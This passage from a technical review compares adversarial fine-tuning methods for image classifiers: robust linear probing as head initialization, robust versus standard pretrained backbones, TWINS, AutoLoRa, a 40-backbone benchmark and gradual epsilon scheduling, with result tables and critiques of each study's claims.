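| Caltech256 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 83.78 / 55.42 | +6.43 / +6.29 |
| CUB-200 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 74.28 / 32.03 | +3.45 / +0.48 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.45 | 91.55 / 45.57 | +25.70 / +20.78 |
| Average | 76.28 / 40.04 | 79.01 / 37.45 | 84.01 / 46.25 | +7.73 / +6.21 |

The probed head improved both clean and robust accuracy on every dataset. This matters because methods often raise one by lowering the other. The gain in robust accuracy on the bird dataset is small enough to be noise, though, and Hua and colleagues report no repeated runs.

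On CIFAR-10, the probe is a poor classifier under attack, and full fine-tuning then adds more than 23 points of robust accuracy. Fine-tuning from a random head gives nearly the same result, perhaps because 50,000 training images are enough to repair early damage to the features. The case for using both stages is strongest on Caltech256 and CUB-200, where the final model has higher clean and robust accuracy than either the probe or the model that started from a random head.

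AutoAttack gave the same ordering. Its average isn't comparable with the PGD average because Hua and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the rest.

| Dataset (AutoAttack budget) | Random head | Probe alone | Probed head, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 54.9 | 26.6 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 31.8 | 18.4 | 32.7 |
| Caltech256 (4/255) | 62.6 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
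| CUB-200 (4/255) | 49.7 | 40.4 | 52.1 |
| Stanford Dogs (4/255) | 42.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Average | 48.3 | 44.9 | 57.0 |

The gain on the bird dataset looks more convincing here, at 2.4 points, and the gain on Caltech256 grows to 7.8 points. Both tests use the same perturbation budget as pretraining, where inherited robustness should help most.

As in Kumar and colleagues' clean experiments, the learning rate complicates the explanation. Full fine-tuning from a random head worked best at a base rate of 0.0005 on all five datasets. From a probed head, the best rate was 0.0001 on four datasets and 0.00005 on Stanford Dogs. The search for the random head included 0.0001, which did worse than 0.0005, so lowering the rate alone would not have produced the gains on those four datasets.

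But a random head has to learn quickly. When Hua and colleagues trained the head by itself, the best rates ranged from 0.05 to 1, which is 100 to 2,000 times the rate they chose for full fine-tuning. Their settings list a single rate for the whole model, so the random head was trained at a rate suited to the backbone. Training a fast head and a slow backbone in one run recovered part of the benefit in Kumar and colleagues' tests, but Hua and colleagues report no such run. They also gave the two-stage models an extra stage of adversarial training without giving the random-head models more epochs to match. Their results show that a probed head is a better start than a random one at a single learning rate, but not how much of the gain requires a separate stage.

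### Adapters, LoRA and bias tuning

Hua and colleagues also used the probed head with three methods that leave most of the backbone frozen. They set the new adapter and LoRA weights to zero so that the second stage would start from exactly the probed model. These are the averages over the five datasets, again with the robust Swin backbone:

| Second stage | Random head, clean / PGD | Probed head, clean / PGD | Gain, clean / PGD | AutoAttack gain |
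|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.28 / 40.04 | 84.01 / 46.25 | +7.73 / +6.21 | +8.7 |
| Adapters | 77.94 / 42.43 | 80.00 / 43.34 | +2.06 / +0.91 | +1.3 |
| LoRA | 77.68 / 42.17 | 81.39 / 44.37 | +3.71 / +2.20 | +3.1 |
| Bias tuning | 79.07 / 43.74 | 81.09 / 44.20 | +2.02 / +0.46 | +1.0 |

Averaged across the four methods, the gains are 3.88 points in clean accuracy and 2.44 in robust accuracy. Hua and colleagues give these figures in their introduction and conference slides, but the caption of their main results table swaps the two, which overstates the robust gain by more than half. The averages also describe none of the methods well, since full fine-tuning gained far more than the others.

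The smaller gains fit the feature-distortion account. When a method can change only a small part of the network, a random head causes less distortion, so probing has less to prevent. With a random head, all three methods already had higher average robust accuracy than full fine-tuning.

Probing first sometimes made these methods worse. Robust accuracy under PGD fell in 6 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, including all three methods on the bird dataset. Bias tuning on that dataset dropped from 29.88% to 25.70% under PGD and from 46.2% to 43.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Hua and colleagues describe the results on the datasets where probing alone does not win as comparable or better, which is too generous for bias tuning on the bird dataset.

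On Caltech256, fine-tuning after the probe hardly changed these methods' results. Bias tuning from the probed head reached 81.78% clean and 54.49% robust accuracy, compared with 81.79% and 54.47% for the probe alone. The validation search had picked a base learning rate of 0.00001, the lowest in the table of chosen settings. Almost all of the gain over bias tuning from a random head therefore came from the linear probe.

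Hua and colleagues describe full fine-tuning from a probed head as the new state of the art. They compare it with TWINS, which fine-tunes two copies of a network while keeping one copy's pretraining statistics fixed, and AutoLoRA, which handles clean and attacked images in separate branches. In their original papers, which used ResNet-50 backbones, TWINS averaged 74.38% clean and 36.41% robust accuracy, and AutoLoRA averaged 69.62% and 39.32%. The Swin backbone with a random head already beats both methods on both averages, so it is hard to tell from this comparison how much the probed head contributes to the improvement over them.

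### Stanford Dogs

About two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning comes from Stanford Dogs, the dataset where the second stage had the least effect. The probe and the two-stage model have the same clean accuracy (91.55%) and the same AutoAttack accuracy at both budgets (73.5% at 4/255 and 30.9% at 8/255). Under PGD, the two-stage model is ahead by 0.12 points, or about ten of the 8,580 test images. The low learning rate and the use of the best validation epoch may together have produced a model very close to the probe.

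Zhao and Bagchi repeated the experiment with a robust Swin backbone from the same public collection. They used a different optimiser and trained and tested each model at the same budget.

| Stanford Dogs, clean / ten-step PGD | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random head, full fine-tuning | 69.11 / 39.28 | 65.28 / 24.48 |
| Robust probe alone | 91.47 / 68.96 | 88.02 / 34.15 |
| Robust probe, then full fine-tuning | 89.39 / 64.64 | 86.15 / 36.56 |

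Their results confirm that starting from a linear probe works much better than starting from a random head. They also show that adversarial fine-tuning after the probe can do harm. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by 4.3. At 8/255, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points but raised robust accuracy by 2.4. The backbone was pretrained at 4/255, so its features already suited the weaker attack, and further training could help more against the stronger one.

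Hua and colleagues offer the same explanation for why their probe does so much worse at 8/255. PGD partly understates that weakness. At 8/255, the probe scores about 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while full fine-tuning from a random head scores only about 5 points lower. The gain from probing first is therefore 10.8 points under AutoAttack, about half the gain under PGD. Adapters with a random head reached 36.3% under AutoAttack, higher than the two-stage model, but had lower clean accuracy.

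A more basic problem is that Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues took the dataset's photographs from ImageNet (*Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*). *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification* (2017) warns that public pretrained models have an unfair advantage on this dataset because their training data includes its test images. That paper's experiments used a version of ImageNet without the 120 breeds.

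The robust backbone had thus been trained on attacked versions of the test photographs, with the correct breed labels. Its original head had a row of weights for each breed. Replacing that head with random weights discarded those rows, and linear probing only had to recover similar ones. It may have been best to leave such a backbone unchanged during fine-tuning.

Only one source indicates how much the repeated images matter. In *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization*, Sermanet, Frome and Real (2014) removed the Stanford Dogs test images from the ImageNet training set and pretrained a standard GoogLeNet on the rest. Its accuracy on the dogs was 3% lower than with the full set. That drop is far too small to explain a 25.70-point gap in clean accuracy, but the pretraining set still contained other photographs of the same breeds. The figure also doesn't measure the effect on robust accuracy,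 which could be larger because adversarial training is prone to overfitting.

The dog results are still good evidence that a random head can cause damage, because end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning started with a backbone that could separate these breeds and finished at 65.85% clean accuracy. But the results are poor evidence of how much probing would help on a new task, where the backbone has seen neither the classes nor the test images. The bird results may have a milder form of the same problem. *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB* quotes a warning from the CUB web page that the dataset's test images may overlap with ImageNet's training images.

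Without Stanford Dogs, the average gain for full fine-tuning falls from 7.7 to 3.2 points in clean accuracy, from 6.2 to 2.6 under PGD, and from 8.7 to 3.1 under AutoAttack. Under PGD, LoRA's gain falls to 0.9 points, and adapters and bias tuning no longer gain, with average changes of −0.1 and −0.6 points.

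## The case that the backbone must be robust first

Robust linear initialization works by preserving robustness that the backbone already has. A standard backbone has almost none to preserve, and on this view no choice of head can make up for that. If so, the choice of backbone matters much more than the order of training.

### Why a linear head cannot repair the features

Write $h(x)$ for the features that a frozen backbone computes from an image $x$. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$ can produce any feature vector in the set

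$$R(x) = \{\, h(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog so that the backbone produces identical features for both. Any head, linear or not, then gives the two altered images the same label, so at least one label is wrong.

A linear head can fail even when the sets don't overlap. If it labels two feature vectors as cats, it also labels every point on the straight line between them as a cat, because the difference between two class scores changes at a constant rate along the line. Some of those points may be the features of attacked dog images, which the head would then misclassify.

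Suppose the backbone outputs a single feature, with value −1 for clean cats and +1 for clean dogs, and the head separates them with a threshold. With a robust backbone, an attack might move the value by at most 0.3. Attacked cats stay at or below −0.7 and attacked dogs at or above 0.7, so a threshold of 0 classifies them all correctly. With a standard backbone, the same pixel changes might move the value by 3. Attacked cats can reach 2 and attacked dogs can reach −2, so the threshold would have to be both above 2 and below −2. A threshold of 0 gives perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. A threshold of 5 labels everything a cat even under attack, so half the labels are wrong. Larger head weights don't help, because they multiply the gap between the classes and the effect of the attack by the same factor.

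Real backbones produce hundreds of features, though. If some of them are informative and change little under attack, a head could use those and ignore the rest. Robust linear probing is a direct way to look for such features, since it trains the head to keep the loss low on attacked images.

### Six methods on standard backbones

Hua and colleagues tested robust linear probing on two standard backbones, a vision transformer (ViT) and a Swin Transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, the ViT's accuracy was 0.21% on CIFAR-10 and 0.50% on Caltech256, and the Swin's was 1.62% and 0.60%. A head that gave every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack. Probing can score lower because it minimises the loss, not the number of errors. Robust probing on robust backbones of the same two architectures scored between 35.81% and 54.47%.

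The probe on the standard Swin also had poor clean accuracy. It classified 42.13% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, half as many as the probe on the robust Swin.

Hua and colleagues also ran the five methods that change the backbone or add weights to it. The table gives PGD accuracy for the standard and robust Swin backbones. Every run used adversarial training at 8/255 and started from a randomly initialized head.

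| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech256, standard | Caltech256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 51.79 | 59.12 | 34.77 | 49.13 |
| LoRA | 47.67 | 56.88 | 0.28 | 50.25 |
| Visual prompts | 35.12 | 57.38 | 18.36 | 53.07 |
| Bias tuning | 35.02 | 56.94 | 1.44 | 52.43 |
| Adapters | 32.83 | 55.70 | 10.27 | 52.73 |
| Linear probing | 1.62 | 37.30 | 0.60 | 54.47 |

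On Caltech256, full fine-tuning has the lowest robust accuracy of the six methods with the robust Swin and by far the highest with the standard Swin. It also has the highest robust accuracy with the standard ViT on both datasets. One would expect this if a standard backbone has to change before it can be robust.

Two of the Caltech256 scores probably come from failed training runs. Bias tuning's clean and robust accuracy are both 1.44%, which suggests that the model gave nearly every image the same label. The same method reached 16.07% robust accuracy with the standard ViT. LoRA's accuracy on the standard Swin is 0.29% even on clean images, which is worse than random guessing.

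Full fine-tuning on Caltech256 also reached higher clean accuracy with the robust Swin (77.35%) than with the standard one (62.71%). The size of the benefit depends on the dataset. With full fine-tuning, the robust ViT's robust accuracy was only 1.2 points higher than the standard one's on CIFAR-10, but 10.8 points higher on Caltech256. CIFAR-10 has almost 90 times as many training images per class, so fine-tuning has far more data to learn robustness from.

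Hua and colleagues then tested whether a much larger pretraining dataset could replace robust pretraining. They fine-tuned the ViT from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Full fine-tuning gave 45.26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% on Caltech256, both lower than with the standard ImageNet ViT (50.45% and 25.91%). Adapters reached a slightly higher 6.60% on Caltech256. This was the only case in which full fine-tuning of a non-robust backbone did not give the highest robust accuracy. The lowest base learning rate they tried for full fine-tuning from a random head was 0.0001, and a lower one might have suited CLIP better.

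A standard backbone may need to change only a little to become much more robust. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, ran one epoch of adversarial training on a standard ViT to find the weights with the largest gradients, then trained only those weights. On CIFAR-10, training 1% of the weights gave 43.71% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, while training all of them gave 43.60%. Clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. The choice of weights mattered greatly, since training a random 5% gave only 11.92% accuracy under attack. The result may depend on having plenty of data, since all three of their datasets had at least 50,000 training images.

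### TWINS and AutoLoRa

*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that standard pretraining does not produce robust features, so standard backbones are much weaker on difficult tasks such as telling bird species apart. The paper compares three starting points for a ResNet-50, using end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255. The randomly initialized model trained for 120 epochs, twice as long as the others. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD.

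| Starting point | Caltech256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 48.99 / 31.78 | 12.38 / 3.73 | 7.27 / 3.59 |
| Standard backbone | 64.66 / 39.86 | 53.30 / 19.68 | 41.99 / 13.32 |
| Robust backbone | 75.90 / 48.37 | 65.74 / 26.60 | 60.09 / 19.80 |

A robust backbone improved clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points and robust accuracy by 6 to 9 points across all three datasets. But Liu and colleagues conclude that robust pretraining is "indispensable", which is too strong. The standard backbone reached 67% to 82% of the robust backbone's robust accuracy. On the bird dataset, standard pretraining added 16 points of robust accuracy over random weights, and robust pretraining added another 7.

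Another of their experiments shows that a robust backbone doesn't guarantee a good probe. They froze the weights of the robust ResNet-50 and trained the head on attacked images. Robust accuracy on Caltech256 was 36.17%, compared with 48.37% for full fine-tuning, whereas the probe had beaten full fine-tuning with the robust Swin. The network still updated the means and variances that it uses to rescale its internal values, so this was not quite linear probing. Those updates may have reduced robustness somewhat, since TWINS is based on the idea that the pretrained means and variances help to preserve it.

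In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) also designed their method for robust backbones. They gave clean images a separate branch because they found that clean and attacked images pull the backbone's weights in conflicting directions. To test how much the method depends on robust pretraining, they pretrained ResNet-18 backbones with different perturbation budgets (0 means a standard backbone) and fine-tuned them all with a budget of 8/255. The baseline in the table trains the whole network on both kinds of image, and the figures are accuracy under PGD.

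| Pretraining budget | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, AutoLoRa | Textures, baseline | Textures, AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 13.33 | 27.21 | 7.23 | 9.63 |
| 1/255 | 26.33 | 29.97 | 23.62 | 24.41 |
| 4/255 | 30.08 | 32.71 | 23.49 | 27.34 |
| 8/255 | 31.44 | 33.31 | 25.48 | 27.63 |

The results on textures, a dataset with only 2,760 training images, are some of the best evidence for robust pretraining. With a standard backbone, neither method reached 10%, and TWINS reached 8.72%. Pretraining with a budget of 1/255 raised AutoLoRa's score by almost 15 points, and increasing the budget to 8/255 added only three more.

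On CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training images, the fine-tuning method mattered more. AutoLoRa doubled the baseline's robust accuracy from the standard backbone and slightly beat the baseline with a backbone pretrained at 1/255. All these figures are probably a little high, because Xu and colleagues picked each run's best epoch by its accuracy on the attacked test images.

### A benchmark of 40 backbones

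The experiments above cover only a few architectures, whereas *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 40 backbones and two training losses. The losses are the usual adversarial loss and TRADES, which combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Heuillet and colleagues trained every combination on six datasets with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images. They used full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. The training attacks had a budget of 4/255, half the budget Hua and colleagues used, and full fine-tuning could use different learning rates for the head and the backbone.

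Each model was tested on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur and snow, and under AutoAttack with three measures of perturbation size. The accuracies over five tests and six datasets sum to at most 30, so dividing the sum by 30 gives the average accuracy.

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, models with standard backbones ranked first through eighth. The best was ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and fine-tuned with TRADES. It averaged 66%, while the best model with a robust backbone ranked ninth and averaged 55%. ConvNeXt-base's score must come partly from accuracy under attack, because even if it had classified every clean and corrupted image correctly, it would have needed to average 43% under the three attacks to reach 66%.

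Some of that lead comes from the larger pretraining dataset, because all five robust backbones used the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Each of the five has a standard counterpart with the same basic architecture and pretraining dataset, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the average accuracies after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning:

| Architecture | Usual loss, standard | Usual loss, robust | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust |
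|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | 48.0 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 47.3 | 35.4 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| ViT-base | 37.7 | 25.8 | 41.7 | 30.9 |
| DeiT-small | 28.0 | 37.2 | 22.9 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 26.3 | 39.3 | 29.6 | 32.8 |

The standard backbone did better in five of the ten comparisons. The ResNet-50 results agree with those of Liu and colleagues, but the ViT-base results conflict with those of Hua and colleagues, whose robust ViT was clearly better on Caltech256. The two studies used different robust weights, attack budgets and tuning procedures, so it is hard to say why their results differ. The averages also include results on clean and corrupted images, so a standard backbone could have a higher average and still do worse under attack.

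The benchmark also casts doubt on the finding that CLIP backbones are a poor choice. A CLIP version of ConvNeXt-base came fourth with TRADES and averaged 65%, while a CLIP ViT-base averaged 43%. Hua and colleagues tested CLIP only with a ViT, so the architecture may partly explain their poor result.

Robust backbones did best when there was little fine-tuning, taking the first four places after five epochs, though no model averaged more than 26%. The batches held 1,042 images, more than the flower dataset's training set, so five epochs on that dataset meant only five weight updates. A backbone that is already robust has a large advantage in so short a run.

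The linear probing ranking supports Hua and colleagues. Robust backbones took the top eight places. The next two went to EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, with average accuracies of 3.3% and 1.8%, while blind guessing would average about 1.8% on these datasets. Three of the five tests behind the ranking are attacks, and EfficientNet-B0 probably placed so high because most other probes on standard backbones did worse than guessing under attack.

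The claim that the backbone must be robust first is well supported for linear probing, where the backbone can't change, but it is too strong for full fine-tuning, which made some standard backbones robust with only a few thousand training images.

### The shortage of robust backbones

A robust backbone may not be available to download, even where it would be better. Robust pretraining with three-step PGD takes roughly four times the compute of ordinary pretraining. Liu and colleagues used published robust weights because adversarial pretraining on ImageNet takes so long.

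Robust backbones may also benefit less from being larger than standard ones do. In the benchmark, the average score was 12% higher for large robust backbones (80 to 90 million weights) than for medium-sized ones (25 to 30 million). For standard backbones with supervised pretraining, it was 43% higher. The robust figure comes from only five backbones, and the medium-sized ones already scored well, which left less room for improvement.

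Anyone who needs a small network, or one pretrained on more than the 1,000-class ImageNet, will therefore usually have to start from a standard backbone. Robust probing alone won't work on a standard backbone, so the backbone has to change during fine-tuning. A probed head might still be a better starting point than a random one. Another option is to begin fine-tuning with clean images and strengthen the attack gradually.

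## The case for raising the attack strength gradually

Hua and colleagues attribute the damage in adversarial fine-tuning to the randomly initialized head, but Ngnawé and colleagues attribute it to full-strength attacks in the first epochs, which they say keep a standard backbone from adapting to the new task. All of the models in Ngnawé and colleagues' study start with a random head and train it together with the backbone.

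They fine-tuned six standard backbones on Caltech256 and the bird, dog, car and aircraft datasets. A ViT and a ResNet-50 had ordinary ImageNet pretraining. A Swin and a ConvNeXt had first trained on the larger 22,000-class version. Another ViT and ConvNeXt had CLIP training on about two billion captioned images. Each run lasted 50 epochs, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 or 8/255. The attack was APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, with seven steps in training and ten in testing. Unless another attack is named, the robust accuracies below are for the ten-step attack at the training budget.

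### Suboptimal transfer and delayed adaptation

The first experiment trained the Swin and the ImageNet ViT at fixed attack strengths from 1/255 to 9/255 and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning. Even at 1/255, accuracy dropped by as much as 14%. At 4/255, the smallest drop on any dataset was 10%, and in the worst cases clean accuracy fell below 5%. The severity of this suboptimal transfer depended more on the dataset than on the backbone. At 4/255, the Swin reached 79.97% on Caltech256, 60.20% on the cars dataset and 7.70% on the aircraft dataset.

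In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy climbs from the first epoch, but under a fixed-strength attack it can stay near chance for much of the run. Ngnawé and colleagues define the start of learning as the first epoch in which clean validation accuracy passes 5%. For the Swin at 4/255, that was around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Stronger attacks lengthened the delay, and longer delays were strongly correlated with more severe suboptimal transfer (a correlation of more than 0.9).

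That correlation doesn't prove that the delay causes the poor result. Both numbers come from the same accuracy curve, and a run that never passes 5% automatically has the longest delay and one of the lowest final accuracies. If lost time were the only problem, longer training would fix it, but every run stopped at 50 epochs, so these runs can't test that. The learning rate also falls during training, so a model that starts to learn at epoch 30 learns at well under half the peak rate. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

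### Why a strong attack can stall training

An explanation for the stall already existed for networks trained from random weights. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a model that has one weight $\theta$, one training input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$. On the clean input, the loss falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative, so training lowers $\theta$ from zero.

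Suppose an attacker can move $x$ by up to 0.6. For a negative $\theta$, the worst input is 0.4, and the loss still falls as $\theta$ decreases, only more slowly. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can move $x$ to −0.2, which reverses its sign. Every nonzero $\theta$ now gives a higher loss than $\theta = 0$, so the best available model ignores its input.

The paper proves that, for linear classifiers, setting all the weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss when the attack budget is above some threshold. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but experiments on two small image datasets showed the same pattern. Larger budgets made it harder for training to leave its starting region, and some runs ended with a model that gave every image the same label.

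Strong attacks also make the gradient less stable. For two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the gradients of the adversarial loss satisfy

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. Without an attack, the last term is zero, so nearly equal weights have nearly equal gradients. An attack can make the gradient jump, because a tiny change in the weights can make a quite different perturbation the worst one. In the one-weight example, the slope at $\theta = 0$ jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 with a budget of 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 with a budget of 1.2. Large budgets therefore make training more sensitive to the learning rate. The paper's remedy was to raise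 the budget from a low value, in repeated cycles.

A standard backbone may be in much the same position at the start of adversarial fine-tuning, since a full-strength attack can push the features of one class into the region of another. The Swin's results on the cars at 4/255 fit this, as its clean and adversarial losses were nearly equal for the first 20 epochs at fixed strength. When an attack barely raises the loss, it suggests that the model's output hardly depends on the image.

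### The schedule

Ngnawé and colleagues call their method Epsilon-Scheduling. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the target budget, training in epoch $t$ uses the budget $\varepsilon(t) = \alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, where

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[2pt] 1 & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

The schedule uses $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$. Training is ordinary full fine-tuning on clean images until epoch 12. The perturbation budget then rises linearly until epoch 37, and the remaining 13 epochs run at full strength. For a target of 4/255, the budget grows by 0.16/255 per epoch and reaches 1.28/255 in epoch 20. The clean epochs need no attack, which saves roughly a fifth of the compute.

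Both values came from measurements on existing runs. Ordinary fine-tuning of the Swin on the aircraft dataset took 11 epochs to reach 90% of its final validation accuracy, and the average delay at fixed strength was about 37 epochs. The same two values applied to every backbone, dataset and budget.

Linear warm-ups of this kind had mixed results in adversarial training from scratch. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained a small transformer on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255. Raising the perturbation budget over the first 20 epochs increased clean accuracy from 48.46% to 56.10% and robust accuracy from 30.48% to 34.88%. For a larger transformer on all of ImageNet, a ten-epoch warm-up added only 0.30 points to clean accuracy and 0.66 points to accuracy under AutoAttack. Weaker data augmentation then added 9.42 points under AutoAttack,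 so the warm-up was a minor part of their recipe.

### Expected robustness

A schedule that spends fewer epochs at full strength may gain clean accuracy and lose robust accuracy. To compare such models with a single number, Ngnawé and colleagues average the accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\text{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \text{Acc}_\varepsilon \, d\varepsilon$$

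They call this expected robustness and estimate it by testing at every multiple of 1/255 and joining the points with straight lines. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on clean images and 70%, 58%, 45% and 30% at attack strengths of 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. The averages of neighbouring values are 75%, 64%, 51.5% and 37.5%, and the mean of these is the expected robustness, 57.0%. A second model that scores 60%, 54%, 47%, 39% and 30% on the same five tests has the same accuracy at 4/255, but its expected robustness is only 46.3%.

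Expected robustness has a clear meaning if attack strength is random, with every strength up to the target equally likely. But an attacker who can use the whole budget has no reason to use less, so robust accuracy at the target is still the relevant measure for that threat. Clean accuracy also counts directly toward expected robustness, and the schedule improves clean accuracy most.

### Results by dataset

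The table averages the six standard backbones. Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and expected robustness.

| Dataset | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.37 / 3.47 / 4.66 | 69.23 / 29.82 / 49.69 | 2.58 / 1.77 / 2.14 | 64.83 / 20.52 / 41.34 |
| Cars | 25.73 / 14.22 / 19.99 | 82.43 / 45.33 / 65.29 | 4.65 / 2.50 / 3.45 | 77.25 / 28.45 / 54.16 |
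| Birds | 47.24 / 23.56 / 35.07 | 77.39 / 34.60 / 56.64 | 19.45 / 5.26 / 11.38 | 70.16 / 17.44 / 42.31 |
| Dogs | 46.00 / 18.82 / 31.99 | 70.82 / 21.50 / 45.61 | 19.95 / 5.66 / 11.95 | 59.02 / 8.59 / 30.06 |
| Caltech256 | 65.42 / 43.00 / 54.27 | 81.02 / 48.93 / 65.73 | 50.37 / 25.67 / 37.51 | 75.48 / 33.55 / 54.50 |

The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness for every backbone on every dataset at both budgets. On the aircraft dataset at 4/255, it produced a usable classifier where fixed-strength training failed almost completely. The gains were much smaller on Caltech256, where fixed-strength training already worked fairly well. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily separated ImageNet classes, the two methods differed in robust accuracy at 4/255 by less than half a point for both backbones tested.

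Fixed-strength training gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule in 9 of the 30 combinations of backbone and dataset at 4/255, and in 2 of 30 at 8/255. All nine cases at 4/255 involve the four non-CLIP backbones on Caltech256, the birds or the dogs, so fixed strength was better in 9 of those 12 combinations. On the dogs, it was better with all four backbones, by 2.6 to 5.3 points. On Caltech256, the average robust accuracy of these four backbones fell from 50.1% to 48.6% with the schedule, so the gain in the table comes entirely from the two CLIP models.

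When training at a fixed attack strength succeeds, the schedule often raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy somewhat. On the cars dataset, however, it raised robust accuracy by about 14 points for both the Swin and the ConvNeXt, even though they reached 60.20% and 69.60% clean accuracy with the attack strength fixed at 4/255.

The CLIP backbones changed the most. At a fixed attack strength of 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt averaged 24.09% clean and 14.38% robust accuracy over the five datasets. With the schedule, it averaged 80.74% and 49.09%, the highest robust accuracy of the six backbones. On Caltech256 at 8/255, the scheduled CLIP ViT reached 33.70% robust accuracy, while Hua and colleagues measured 5.29% after fixed-strength fine-tuning of a CLIP ViT. The two groups' settings differ, but the gap suggests that CLIP's poor results came largely from how the fine-tuning was done.

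The scheduled models' robust accuracy was just 0.6 to 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD. The AutoAttack tests covered only the Swin on the aircraft and cars datasets.

### Order, speed and the abrupt switch

The schedule lowers the average attack strength and puts weaker attacks first, and either could explain the gains. Ngnawé and colleagues separated these explanations by training models with a budget drawn at random for each epoch, uniformly between zero and the target. The average strength is half the target, the same as the schedule's average over its 50 epochs. On the aircraft dataset at 4/255, the Swin trained with random strengths reached 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% with the schedule. This is the most direct evidence that strong attacks do more harm early in training than late.

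They also varied $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the Swin on the cars. Each cell in the last two columns gives clean, then robust accuracy.

| Clean images until epoch | Full strength from epoch | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed strength) | 60.2 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4 / 44.7 | 63.3 / 21.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 / 40.3 | 75.4 / 19.9 |
| 5 | 5 (abrupt) | 64.2 / 29.5 | 4.2 / 2.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 / 48.6 | 74.8 / 26.0 |
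| 12 | 12 (abrupt) | 1.9 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 / 47.3 | 78.1 / 26.6 |
| 12 | 37 (default) | 84.7 / 43.2 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 / 35.8 | 81.1 / 16.6 |
| 25 | 25 (abrupt) | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |

(The main results give the fixed-strength run slightly different figures, with 29.7% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 13.2% clean accuracy at 8/255.)

Clean training alone doesn't prepare the model for the attack. When training switched abruptly to 4/255 at epoch 12, after both the backbone and the head had adapted to the cars, validation accuracy fell back to its starting level and never recovered. The final model had 1.9% clean accuracy. This is relevant to linear probing because a probed head also goes straight into full-strength training. Switching at epoch 5 didn't cause this collapse at 4/255, and the result was close to that of fixed strength from the start, but at 8/255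 the model ended at 4.2% accuracy.

It is unclear why switching earlier does less harm. Ordinary fine-tuning on the car images lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss, so a longer clean phase may leave the model further from a robust solution. Xu and colleagues had found a similar conflict between the gradients from clean and attacked images. Switching earlier also gives the model more epochs to recover.

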